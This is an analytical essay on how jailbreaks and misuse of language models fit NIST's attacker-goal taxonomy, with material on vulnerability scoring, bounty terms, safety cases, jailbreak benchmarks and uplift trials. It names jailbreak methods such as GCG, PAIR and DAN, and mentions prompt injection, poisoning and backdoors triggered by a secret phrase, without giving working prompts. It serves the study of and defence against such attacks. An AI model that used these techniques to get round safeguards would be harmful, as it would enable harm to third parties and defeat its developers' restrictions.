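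CVSS 4.0 lets a supplier note a safety risk alongside the score, and an organisation that adjusts the score for its own circumstances can raise it when a flaw could physically injure someone. These options suit cases such as a hijacked medical pump, but they would do little to account for the harm to the women whose photographs Grok altered, because that harm was not physical.

The only serious harm from a jailbreak may come later, from what the attacker does with the output, and the CVSS base score doesn't measure that harm. A defender of CVSS could say that the score was never meant to measure all the harm an attacker might do. It also leaves out what a thief does with stolen medical records, but it still rates the theft highly because the records are no longer confidential.

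### Fifty-six attacks and four scoring systems

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* tests CVSS and three other scoring systems on attacks against language models. It covers 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven classes. Two classes are jailbreaks, one for attackers who can see a model's internal workings ("white-box") and one for attackers who can only send it prompts ("black-box"). The others are prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, inference about training data, and poisoning.

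Besides CVSS 3.1, the researchers used DREAD, which averages the ratings of five factors, such as damage and reproducibility. They also used the OWASp Risk Rating, which multiplies likelihood by impact, and SSVC, which uses a series of questions to decide urgency. Three AI systems (GPT-4o, a Llama 3.2 model and Perplexity) rated each attack, and the researchers checked the systems' reasoning and averaged the ratings.

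The study used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, to measure how far the numerical ratings varied. For example, the eight white-box jailbreaks had reproducibility ratings of 9, 6, 7, 6, 9, 8, 6 and 9, with a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.32, so the coefficient is 17.6%. Most ratings varied less. For damage, the coefficient was below 10% in five of the seven classes. Under CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks were scored as coming over a network, and under SSVC, 53 were scored as having a published demonstration.

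The researchers concluded that the existing scoring systems are inadequate because they barely distinguish one attack from another. The ratings are not enough to support that conclusion, because attacks of the same class may be about equally severe and averaging three ratings removes some of the variation. The AI systems also tended to repeat their ratings. GPT-4o gave two jailbreaks identical OWASP ratings until the researchers asked for distinct ones, so some of the variation came from the questioning.

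The disagreements between scoring systems tell us more about classification. These are the averaged ratings for three well-known jailbreak methods:

| Method | CVSS confidentiality | CVSS integrity | OWASP confidentiality | OWASP integrity | SSVC public-safety impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (white-box) | Low | High | 5 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 | Significant |
| PAIR (black-box) | Low | High | 8 out of 10 | 1 out of 10 | Minimal |
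| DAN (black-box) | Low | Low | 9 out of 10 | 1 out of 10 | Significant |

The raters scored PAIR mainly as an attack on integrity under CVSS and almost entirely as an attack on confidentiality under OWASP. Both systems cover these two properties, so the attack itself can't explain the difference. The raters evidently had no stable idea of which property a jailbreak violates. That would make sense if jailbreaks fit the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability badly, but it could also mean that the raters were unreliable.

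The AI systems' ratings may be unreliable. GPT-4o first rated white-box jailbreaks as affecting only confidentiality. The researchers then asked a leading question on the point in dispute, whether such attacks target integrity "given that they involve manipulation of gradients and embeddings", and GPT-4o changed its answer. The researchers had validated their method on nine older software flaws, and the averaged CVSS ratings fully matched the official ones for seven. But the official ratings had been public for years, so the AI systems may have learned them in training.

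Some of the printed scores are also wrong. For instance, two black-box jailbreaks have a CVSS score of 7.2, but the score calculated from their listed ratings is 5.8. The study is therefore better evidence of how easily scorers can disagree about jailbreaks than of how severe any jailbreak is.

SSVC is the only one of the four with a separate question about public safety, which could cover harm to outsiders. Even so, PAIR's impact is rated "minimal" and DAN's "significant", though an attacker could use either to seek the same forbidden text. The danger depends on what the attacker asks for and how capable the model is, and a rating of the method alone leaves both out. The researchers suggest new measures of impact that would include misinformation and harmful output, but did not build them.

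### One form for every flaw

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a way to report jailbreaks without first deciding whether they are security vulnerabilities. It uses the broader word "flaw" for conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This closely resembles the second part of CVE's definition of a vulnerability, but also covers policies on matters other than security.

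They recommend a standard report form for all such flaws. Its fields include the system and version tested, what happened, which policy it violated, how severe and how common the problem is, and whom it affects. A report on the insults could name the former colleague as the person affected, even though the colleague has no account. A report on EchoLeak could name the user whose data leaked. The developer could then send each report to the right team, and researchers who count flaws could sort them by any field.

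Longpre and colleagues also want developers to accept a wider range of reports and to protect good-faith researchers from legal action. A shared form would not require companies to pay for every report, but it could bring in many trivial ones that someone would have to read. Google's experience is mildly encouraging. In the first year it offered rewards for reports about its generative AI products, it received just over 140, and about one in six led to a change, roughly the same proportion as in its wider programme. But those rewards didn't cover jailbreaks, so broader rules might bring in far more reports.

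They also propose a centre that would pass reports to every developer whose models might share a flaw, much as CERT/CC did with the two jailbreaks in 2025. Current bounty terms could hinder this. Anthropic requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may not disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without its express consent, even after the company has resolved it. A researcher who finds a method that also works on a competitor's model would therefore need Anthropic's permission before warning the competitor.

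## Whether misuse needs its own defences and its own measurements

A good reason to make misuse a separate attacker goal would be that preventing it takes different work. The techniques for attacking a model are much the same whatever the attacker wants, but some of the defences differ. The measurements differ more, because the harm from misuse depends on what people do with the output. Companies that run bug bounties already treat jailbreaks differently from security flaws, but perhaps only because they would receive so many reports, which is a weaker reason to separate the two.

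### The same techniques for different goals

In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) used one optimisation method to find prompts that made models produce forbidden text, reveal their hidden instructions, give misleading answers, or waste computing power by running on at length. In NIST's terms, these are misuse, privacy, integrity and availability attacks respectively.

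NIST took the same view in 2025. Its taxonomy notes that many techniques available to a model's own user "generalise across various attacker objectives", and that many methods for getting round refusals also work for extracting data. For this reason, the taxonomy's diagram shows some classes of attack several times.

The newest evidence is weaker. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applied the same set of jailbreaks to requests in eleven categories of harm, including privacy. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons, but only from 17.71% to 20.60% for privacy. The 17.71% figure comes from only 192 replies (24 requests to each of eight models), so the three-point rise could be due to chance.

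The first three attacker goals already share techniques, so shared techniques are a poor reason to reject misuse as a fourth. Poisoning a spam filter's training data can make it block legitimate mail, which harms availability, or let spam through, which harms integrity, yet the two are still treated as separate goals. Because the techniques overlap, a developer who makes a model harder to manipulate gets some protection against all four goals. Most of the defences NIST lists against a model's own user, such as clearly separating the developer's instructions from the user's text, work this way.

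### Bans, missing knowledge and a prepared society

Some other defences that seem specific to misuse also work against other attacks. NIST suggests vetting users and checking their identity, so that a ban is harder to evade. This also works against a user who is trying to extract personal data from the model, but not against an outsider who plants instructions on a web page, because the outsider needs no account. The usefulness of a ban therefore depends more on whether the attacker is a user of the model than on the attacker's goal.

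Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge, either by filtering the training data or by making a trained model "unlearn" it. NIST warns that filtering may leave a model worse at recognising harmful content, and that attackers have recovered supposedly unlearned information. NIST also describes unlearning as a way to remove a person's data from a model, so it isn't only a defence against misuse. But personal data is removed because it belongs to someone, which usually isn't true of a method for making a poison. Removing dangerous knowledge doesn't make a model harder to jailbreak, but it can reduce the harmful information that a successful jailbreak reveals.

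The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models, but it also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.

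This will barely hinder an attacker who needs a single success and can keep trying, but it will do more to hinder one whose plan has ten steps that must all work. If each step succeeded as often as the model passed the test, independently of the others, the whole plan would work 37% of the time with the unfiltered model and 12% with the filtered one. People who test their own systems for weaknesses lose the same help.

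Moonshot had a particular reason to choose this defence because it planned to publish the model's weights. It cannot ban or monitor people who run their own copies, and they can train away any refusals. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals, though someone with suitable data could do it through further training.

The defence most specific to misuse lies outside the model. NIST observes that society can become more resilient to harmful uses of AI, for example if defenders use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders for dangerous sequences. None of this protects the integrity, availability or privacy of a language model. Repairing a hospital's software is ordinary security for the hospital, but the model's developer may still have to decide whether to delay a release until hospitals have made their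 repairs. Those three goals, applied to the developer's own system, give no reason to wait.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research institute GovAI in August 2026, covers five practices: filtering training data, further training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. A conventional security team would recognise monitoring and access control, but would be less familiar with deciding what a product should be unable to do for anyone.

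### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Xander Davies, a co-author, also worked on NIST's 2025 taxonomy.

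The developer begins by measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask, and a paid team of testers tries to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they had got the model to fulfil after a given time.

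Account bans would disrupt this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. A second team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks.

The developer then converts time into risk. The expected damage in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

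where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Experts estimate p(t) for attackers with no assistant and for attackers with an unrestricted one. The curve for the safeguarded assistant comes from

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q).

Here r is the number of requests fulfilled, Q is how many an attacker would make per day without obstacles, and E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards to get r answers. The equation assumes that safeguards delay an attacker's progress without otherwise changing it. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

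Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each lasting 100 days, and each success causes $10 million of damage. Without the assistant, an attacker has a 1% chance of success, so the existing risk is 20 × $10 million × 0.01, or $2 million a year. With an unrestricted assistant, the attacker makes two requests a day and has a 5% chance of success after 100 days, 2% after 50 days and 0.6% after 20.

| Time to evade safeguards, per request | Requests fulfilled in 100 days | Equivalent days with an unrestricted assistant | Chance of success | Uplift per year |
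|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 | 5% | $8 million |
| Half a day | 100 | 50 | 2% | $2 million |
| Two days | 40 | 20 | 0.6% | None, if attackers stop using the assistant |

In the last row, the attacker would do better without the assistant, so the safeguard has prevented uplift even though it failed 40 times. A developer who counted only successful jailbreaks would record 40 violations, even though they would add no risk under the safety case.

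The same formula can be used to compare different kinds of defence. Refusals, filters and bans increase E(r). Clymer and colleagues say that society's preparations reduce either the damage D or the chance of success. Removing knowledge from the model would lower the unrestricted curve.

The imaginary developer also follows three policies. It doesn't release an assistant whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. It keeps testing after release, and lets the testers buy jailbreaks on black markets as an attacker might. If it forecasts that the risk will cross the threshold, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. This estimate depends on invented parameters, so a real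 developer would have to repeat the calculation.

The developer's overall claim is that the assistant adds no more risk than the threshold allows. This depends on three other claims: that the assistant is dangerous only in that it could help novices follow the route the experts studied, that the safeguards and policies keep that risk below the threshold, and that the safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

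Of the three claims, the one about novices is the easiest to doubt. It would not have held for the group that used Claude to break into other organisations, if Anthropic was right that a state sponsored the group. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain parameters, and acknowledge that the argument is hard to make where a few requests can do serious harm. The argument also does little for the former colleague in the earlier example. A page of insults takes one request and a few seconds, so a response that takes a month comes far too late.

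Even so, misuse differs from attacks on integrity, availability and privacy because the safety case subtracts any help that the attacker could have got elsewhere. A company that leaks a customer's messages, by contrast, has violated the customer's privacy even if the thief could have got them elsewhere.

### NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) gives developers voluntary guidance based on similar reasoning. It excludes accidents and defines misuse risk by the probability and size of a deliberate harm. It covers only "marginal" risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools.

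Under the guidance's seven objectives, developers should identify possible misuse before training a model, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft where necessary, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards and publish what they are doing. For each threat, they should describe who might misuse the model, every task that person would have to complete, which tasks the model could help with and what harm would follow. A model that excels at one task may add little risk if another task requires scarce equipment.

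The Institute separates capability tests from attacks on safeguards, because a weak safeguard matters less on a model that lacks dangerous capabilities. It also suggests that developers allow a margin between the risk they estimate and the risk the model may actually pose, since attackers keep learning after a release. Some of the recommendations concern parties other than the developer, including cloud companies, app stores and the government.

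In a footnote, the Institute distinguishes unauthorised access, which is breaking into a system, from unauthorised use, which is misusing legitimate access. It gives jailbreaking and breaking the terms of service as examples of unauthorised use, which counts against the view that a jailbreak is a kind of break-in. Under this distinction, a swindler who gets a model to write a fraudulent letter without defeating any safeguard has also committed unauthorised use, though not misuse enablement under the taxonomy that NIST published two months later.

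The two documents therefore draw the boundary in different places, which is reasonable given their purposes. The taxonomy classifies ways of getting past restrictions, and the guidance helps a developer estimate how much harm to expect. The guidance covers only serious risks to public safety. It mentions intimate images made without consent, so the Grok case is within its scope, but a page of insults about one person probably isn't.

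NIST has apparently never finished its guidance on managing misuse risk. The January 2025 version was a second draft, revised after comments from more than 70 experts. It relied partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked the same month. The consultation closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists NIST as still processing the responses. NIST has since issued other documents in the same series, including AI 800-3, on the statistics of testing language models.

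On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its taxonomy, focused on attacks on AI agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The draft has a new number, SP 2400-102, which may explain why the web page for the 2025 edition doesn't mention it. NIST's keywords for the draft still include "abuse" but not "misuse".

### What a success rate counts

Researchers usually measure jailbreaks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This rate depends on what counts as success, so it doesn't necessarily measure danger. Maple and colleagues found that some studies count any reply without an explicit refusal as a success, others require a serious attempt to answer, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful purpose.

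A benchmark made for the industry consortium MLCommons separates three ideas that a success rate tends to mix. A hazard is a kind of harm, such as violent crime. An attack is a means of getting a model to produce hazardous output. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The benchmark varies the hazard and the attack independently, but it doesn't measure risk, because it has no data on how many people would make such a request or what they would do with the reply.

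Maple and colleagues chose 24 requests in each of eleven categories, 264 in all. They sent each request to eight models, first in plain form and then with jailbreaks applied. They used twelve jailbreaks but reported results for eleven, because their automated evaluator could not handle the other. All eight models had published weights. Each test was a single message and reply, so the results don't cover long conversations or agents.

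The evaluator gives each reply two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" is how far the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable, and "enablement" is how much it increases the user's ability to commit that act. Widely available information gets 1 for enablement, and specific, usable help gets 2. In nine categories, a reply counts as unsafe if either score is 2, but for privacy and sexual content, only the enablement score counts.

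These rules bring the benchmark closer to measuring harm than a check for refusals would. But a reply that cheerfully approves of a crime still counts as unsafe even if it contains no useful information. When the content itself is the harm, as with hate or defamation, a complete text ready to distribute can score 2 for enablement without teaching the user anything.

| Category | Unsafe replies to plain requests | Unsafe replies to jailbreaks | Change in percentage points |
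|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

The jailbreaks made the most difference in the categories where models had refused most reliably. This ranking is useful for judging safeguards but is a poor guide to danger. For example, the unsafe rate under attack was slightly higher for hate than for weapons, which doesn't show that the hateful replies were more dangerous.

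The average increase of 7.57 points also combines different results for smaller and larger models. Three smaller models gave unsafe replies about 21 points more often under attack, so the change for the five larger models must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave unsafe replies less often under attack than with plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, misunderstood the altered requests, or given harmful replies that the evaluator misread, but the results don't show which.

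The evaluator's errors are a serious problem. Compared with human judgements, it passed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates held throughout the benchmark, models that never gave an unsafe reply would still have 37.9% of their replies flagged, about twice the rate reported under attack. The evaluator must therefore have flagged a smaller share of safe replies in the benchmark, possibly because more of them were plain refusals, which are easy to judge. This means nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute figures as precise, and rely more on comparisons between models.

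Human raters also found it harder to agree on how much a reply would help someone than on whether it was unsafe. When nine people rated the same 40 replies, their agreement was 0.88 on whether a reply was unsafe, 0.63 on enablement and 0.54 on legitimization.

### Whether the forbidden answer is any good

A jailbroken model can give a forbidden answer that is useless. StrongREJECT, an earlier test that Maple and colleagues discuss, addresses this by scoring how specific and convincing a reply is, as well as whether the model refused. Its designers argued that counting every non-refusal as a success overstates how well jailbreaks work.

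Nobody can safely check whether instructions for a weapon work, so *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreaks on harmless questions with known answers. The researchers made models refuse questions on subjects such as mathematics, then jailbroke the models and graded their answers. Accuracy fell with all eight kinds of jailbreak, by up to 92%. The loss varied greatly, even between methods that were about equally good at defeating refusals.

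This agrees with the drop in science scores that Cunningham and colleagues measured when they attacked Claude Opus 4. It also means two jailbreaks with the same success rate can pose very different dangers. However, an attacker can choose the method that reduces the quality of the answers least, so the average loss is less reassuring than it looks. A loss of accuracy also matters little for a page of insults, which can hurt people without being accurate.

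### Trials with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare what they achieve. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to the two groups and set them tasks that together represented the main steps of a procedure for making viruses.

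5.2% of the people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. These percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could have detected only a very large difference in this result. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

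Work on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered difficult biology questions and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets with expert results for comparison, novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet.

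The trials measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. A model may explain a procedure well to someone who then makes mistakes carrying it out in the laboratory. The laboratory result is the better guide to whether a novice could make something dangerous, but it is more likely to be out of date, because the models of late 2026 are much more capable than those of mid-2025.

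### A bypass that helps nobody

Suppose a user gets past a model's refusal, but the instructions it gives for making a poison are too vague to follow. Each way of classifying jailbreaks treats this result differently.

| View | Is there a violation? |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Yes, because the model departed from what its developer intended |
| Confidentiality, as leaked knowledge | No, because the user learned nothing of use |
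| Confidentiality, as unauthorised use | Yes, because the user did something the developer had forbidden |
| Harm to third parties | No, though the user may have intended harm |
| NIST's misuse enablement (2025) | Yes, because the user got round a restriction |

NIST's answer is awkward because it records misuse enablement even when the user hasn't enabled any misuse. But Qi and colleagues' reason for studying broken guardrails early also applies here, because the same jailbreak may work on a later model that gives better instructions.

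The user could have written the page of insults without help, so by the standard of marginal risk the model may have added almost nothing, yet the former colleague is still hurt. Uplift is therefore a better measure for weapons, where the attacker's ability limits the harm, than for abuse, where almost anyone has the ability and the model mainly saves time. Uplift can still matter for abuse on a large scale, since a person who would write one cruel page alone might generate a thousand with a model.

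The opposite case, in which a model provides uplift without being jailbroken, may be more common. In the study of computer-based biology tasks, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. If most of them simply asked, a count of successful jailbreaks would have missed most of the help they received.

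## Whether the fourth category is a real extension or a patch

Misuse may need its own defences and measurements even if it isn't the same kind of thing as integrity, availability and privacy. A zoo may need separate keepers for its nocturnal animals, but adding "nocturnal" to a list of mammals, birds and reptiles would put geckos in two categories. Security researchers have long had standards for judging such lists, and we can apply them to NIST's fourth goal.

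### What a sound taxonomy has to do

*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) gives six tests for a set of categories, drawn from a textbook by Edward Amoroso. The categories should not overlap, should together cover every possibility, and should have clear meanings. Different people should sort the same attack in the same way. The categories should also seem natural enough for others to adopt, and be useful for understanding the subject. Logicians would add that a list should divide its subject by one principle at a time, which the zoo's list does not do.

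Howard and Longstaff expected any taxonomy to fail some of these tests, because a taxonomy only approximates reality. They say there are six categories of attacker but list seven. Their categories can also overlap. A hacker's toolkit usually contains scripts, so an attack with a toolkit could go under either heading, and they handled this by always choosing the more sophisticated one.

People who handle incidents are often less strict about categories. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, written for European response teams, warns that it is "not an exclusive taxonomy" and that an incident can belong to several classes. *Types of incidents and taxonomies in the wild mapped to mkII*, from the Czech research network CESNET, criticises Howard and Longstaff's scheme as too rigid to keep up with new types of incident. It recommends leaving room for extensions, so adding a category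 late is not a fault in itself.

NIST claims only some of these virtues for its taxonomy. It aims for acceptance and usefulness, since it wants to give the field "a common language" and to inform later standards. It disclaims completeness, in a field that produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. It also accepts some overlap, listing certain attacks several times because one technique can serve several goals.

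NIST classifies attackers' goals "in terms of the system properties they seek to violate". Availability, integrity and privacy are such properties. NIST then introduces misuse enablement as an "additional category" but names no corresponding property.

### Where the fourth goal sits in an attack

Howard and Longstaff describe an attack as a chain. An attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability and act against a target, which produces an unauthorised result. That result serves an objective, such as money, political gain, damage or a thrill. For example, a thief might use a password-cracking program to log in to a company's server and copy its customer list. The result is disclosure of information, and the objective is to sell the list.

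The triad belongs among the results. Howard and Longstaff noticed that earlier schemes with only three results (corruption, leakage and denial) missed two kinds of intruder. One only wants more access to a system, and the other uses its resources without slowing it down for anyone else. They added a result for each, "increased access" and "theft of resources", and so had already extended the triad to five results in 1998.

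NIST's fourth goal has moved along this chain. The abuse described in NIST (2024) is mostly an objective, since the attacker uses the output to, for example, promote hatred or support a cyberattack. The misuse enablement of 2025 is closer to the action Howard and Longstaff call "bypass", avoiding a process by finding another way to the target. The other three goals are results, but neither version of the fourth clearly is.

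A defender of NIST could reply that getting past a refusal is a result, because the user can now get things from the model that were unavailable before. Howard and Longstaff's "increased access" is similar, and their "theft of resources", defined as unauthorised use, is closer still. But they judge authorisation from the owner's point of view, and there is no attack if the owner approved the result. Under their scheme, a request for a bikini picture of a stranger would probably not have counted as an attack on Grok before X restricted Grok's image editing.

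### Earlier additions to the triad

Security researchers have added to the triad several times, usually with a property that a system or its information can lose. Huang and colleagues, for example, added privacy in 2011. A classifier that leaks its training data has lost privacy even if it makes no errors.

Donn Parker, a computer crime researcher, proposed six elements of information security in 1998. He kept confidentiality, integrity and availability and added possession, authenticity and utility. If a thief steals a sealed envelope that contains a bank card and its PIN, the owner has lost possession of the PIN, though it remains confidential until the thief opens the envelope. If a company encrypts its records and loses the key, the records still exist unaltered but have lost their utility. Parker's critics thought some of these additions could fit under the original three, but all of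 the additions describe the information rather than the attacker.

STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, looks more like NIST's list because it names what attackers do. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. But STRIDE also pairs each threat with the property it violates. For instance, spoofing an identity defeats authentication, and elevating privileges defeats authorisation.

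| Source | Addition | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2011 | Privacy violation | Secrecy of the system's data and its users' data |
| Howard and Longstaff, 1998 | Increased access, theft of resources | The owner's control over who uses the system |
| Parker, 1998 | Loss of possession, authenticity or utility | The three named properties |
| STRIDE, 1999 | Spoofing, repudiation, elevation of privilege | Authentication, non-repudiation, authorisation |
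| NIST, 2024 | Abuse | None named |
| NIST, 2025 | Misuse enablement | None named |

STRIDE shows that a category named after an attacker's behaviour can be sound if someone can name the matching property. For misuse enablement, this would be something like "the owner's restrictions hold". A system can gain or lose that property, and a tester can measure it. The 2024 category is harder to repair this way because its natural counterpart, that the system does no harm to outsiders, depends on what people do with the output and how well society can cope with it.

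Naming abuse directly also has an older precedent. In 1989 Parker and Peter Neumann sorted computer misuse into categories based on reported cases. Howard and Longstaff reproduce the list with Amoroso's examples. One category is "indirect abuse", such as using another system to create a malicious program, which is what someone does today by getting a chatbot to write malware. Amoroso found the list less intuitive than the three familiar threats, but conceded that it was "hard to dispute its suitability" because it came from actual incidents. Nine years later, Parker's own six elements left out indirect abuse, presumably because it isn't a property of information.

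### Seven cases under five schemes

The table sorts seven cases under the 2010 triad, both versions of NIST's taxonomy, the broad view of integrity as behaviour the developer intended, and a grid. The grid gives each case two entries, the property that failed and the party harmed. It uses the broad meaning of integrity and allows "none" as a property. The 2010 scheme, which Barreno and colleagues drew up for filters, had no privacy goal, but adding one would not change any of these answers.

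| Case | 2010 triad | NIST 2024 | NIST 2025 | Broad integrity | Grid: property, then party harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons instructions by jailbreak | None, or integrity if a filter erred | Abuse | Misuse or integrity | Integrity | Integrity; outsiders |
| Harmful images from a permissive model | None | Abuse | None | None | None; outsiders |
| Company bot made to embarrass its owner | None | Unclear | Misuse or integrity | Integrity | Integrity; owner |
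| Hidden instruction makes an assistant defraud its user | Integrity | Abuse or integrity | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity; user |
| Agent jailbroken to break into another network | None | Abuse | Misuse or integrity | Integrity | Agent's integrity and network's confidentiality; outsiders |
| Refusals trained out of a downloaded model | None | None yet | Misuse, if the developer is still the owner | Disputed | Disputed; nobody yet |
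| Phishing text from an unrestricted model | None | Abuse | None | None | None; outsiders |

The 2010 scheme doesn't cover five of the seven cases. That is hardly a criticism, since its designers limited it to programs that sort inputs into two classes. It does apply to a later stage of the last case, if the phishing email gets past the recipient's spam filter. The filter then produces a false negative, and the attack on it is the one Barreno and colleagues had in mind, but their account doesn't include the model that wrote the email.

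NIST's 2024 wording works best for harm to outsiders. The company bot is a less clear case, because a customer who makes a delivery firm's chatbot swear has repurposed it, as the definition requires, but has done nothing like the examples. The hidden instruction fits two categories, because NIST lists fraud under abuse, but the false output that enables the fraud meets the definition of an integrity violation.

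Under the 2025 wording, both jailbreaks in the table fit two categories, and so does the company bot if its owner had restricted it. In each case a user has circumvented a restriction and also made the system "misperform against its intended objectives". NIST could settle this with a rule like Howard and Longstaff's for toolkits. If misuse enablement took priority whenever the model's own user defeated a restriction, all three cases would belong there alone. The hidden instruction already has a single category in the running text, although NIST's diagram also shows indirect prompt injection under misuse.

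Even with such a rule, the 2025 wording does not cover the permissive model or the unrestricted model, and neither does the broad view of integrity. Both are also unclear about the downloaded model, because someone has to decide whether the original developer or the person running the copy sets the standard. The 2025 category therefore covers no case in the table that broad integrity misses. It gives a separate name to some of the cases broad integrity already includes, while the 2024 category added cases that broad integrity does not include.

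The grid is precise enough to put only the permissive and unrestricted models in the same place, but its second entry requires someone to know or guess who was harmed. A tester who extracts weapons instructions and deletes them has harmed nobody, and would have to record who might have been harmed. Two testers could easily disagree about that, particularly if the output were a page of insults that the user might have wanted only as a joke. If the property is entered as "none", it is also unclear whether the case is an attack on an AI system at all.

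### Supply chain attacks in the same list

NIST's index also lists "supply chain attacks" (NISTAML.05), a heading that groups attacks by how they arrive, through components a developer gets from someone else, rather than by the attacker's goal. It follows availability (.01), integrity (.02), privacy (.03) and misuse (.04). The index for predictive AI has the same heading but skips .04, so supply chain attacks come directly after privacy.

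Attackers use the supply chain as a means to some other goal. Someone who publishes a model with a hidden flaw may want it to write insecure code, which is an integrity violation, or to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse when the prompt contains a secret phrase, which enables misuse.

The mixture makes the index harder to use. Model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, has one number under availability (.011), another under integrity (.026) and a third under supply chains (.051). Two analysts could therefore correctly record the same poisoned model under different numbers. "Clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker cannot change the labels on the training examples, however, has the same number (.012) under both availability and integrity.

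NIST's numbered index lists supply chains, although its running text doesn't call them a goal. NIST can fairly defend including them because readers will want to look them up. But their inclusion means that a place in the list is little evidence that misuse is the same sort of thing as integrity.

### Who has adopted a fourth goal

Robust Intelligence (2024), which employed two of the January 2024 edition's four authors, announced the taxonomy's new goal within days as an attacker objective "unique to generative AI". Hyrum Anderson, one of the two, said in the announcement that taxonomies have a lasting effect by improving communication in a fast-moving field. By that standard, a category succeeds if other people use it.

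The best-known later schemes have mostly gone their own way:

| Scheme | How it is organised | Where jailbreaks or their harm appear |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 2025 list for language models | Ten risks | Within prompt injection |
| OWASP's AI Exchange | Three attacker goals: disclose, deceive, disrupt | No separate goal |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques | Jailbreaking is a technique, and "external harms" are a separate kind of impact |
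| ETSI's 2025 baseline requirements | Thirteen principles across a system's life | No list of attacker goals |
| ISO/IEC 27000 | Confidentiality, integrity and availability, with other properties as optional additions | Not addressed |

Three of these are weak evidence either way. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, wrote requirements for developers, who can follow them without a theory of what attackers want. OWASP's ten risks are not goals. The ISO vocabulary covers information security in general, though its optional additions, such as authenticity and accountability, are all properties.

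The AI Exchange sorts attackers' goals into only three types, disclose, deceive and disrupt, which correspond to violating confidentiality, integrity and availability. MITRE ATLAS comes closest to NIST's idea. Its external harms include damage to a system's users and to society, so an analyst can record a jailbreak and harm to the public separately. This covers what the 2024 category was for without adding a fourth goal.

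Academic surveys also still use the triad. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, published in March 2026, describes privacy, integrity and availability as the common way to classify attacks by their consequences. One of its tables assigns ten kinds of attack to these goals and puts jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning under integrity alone.

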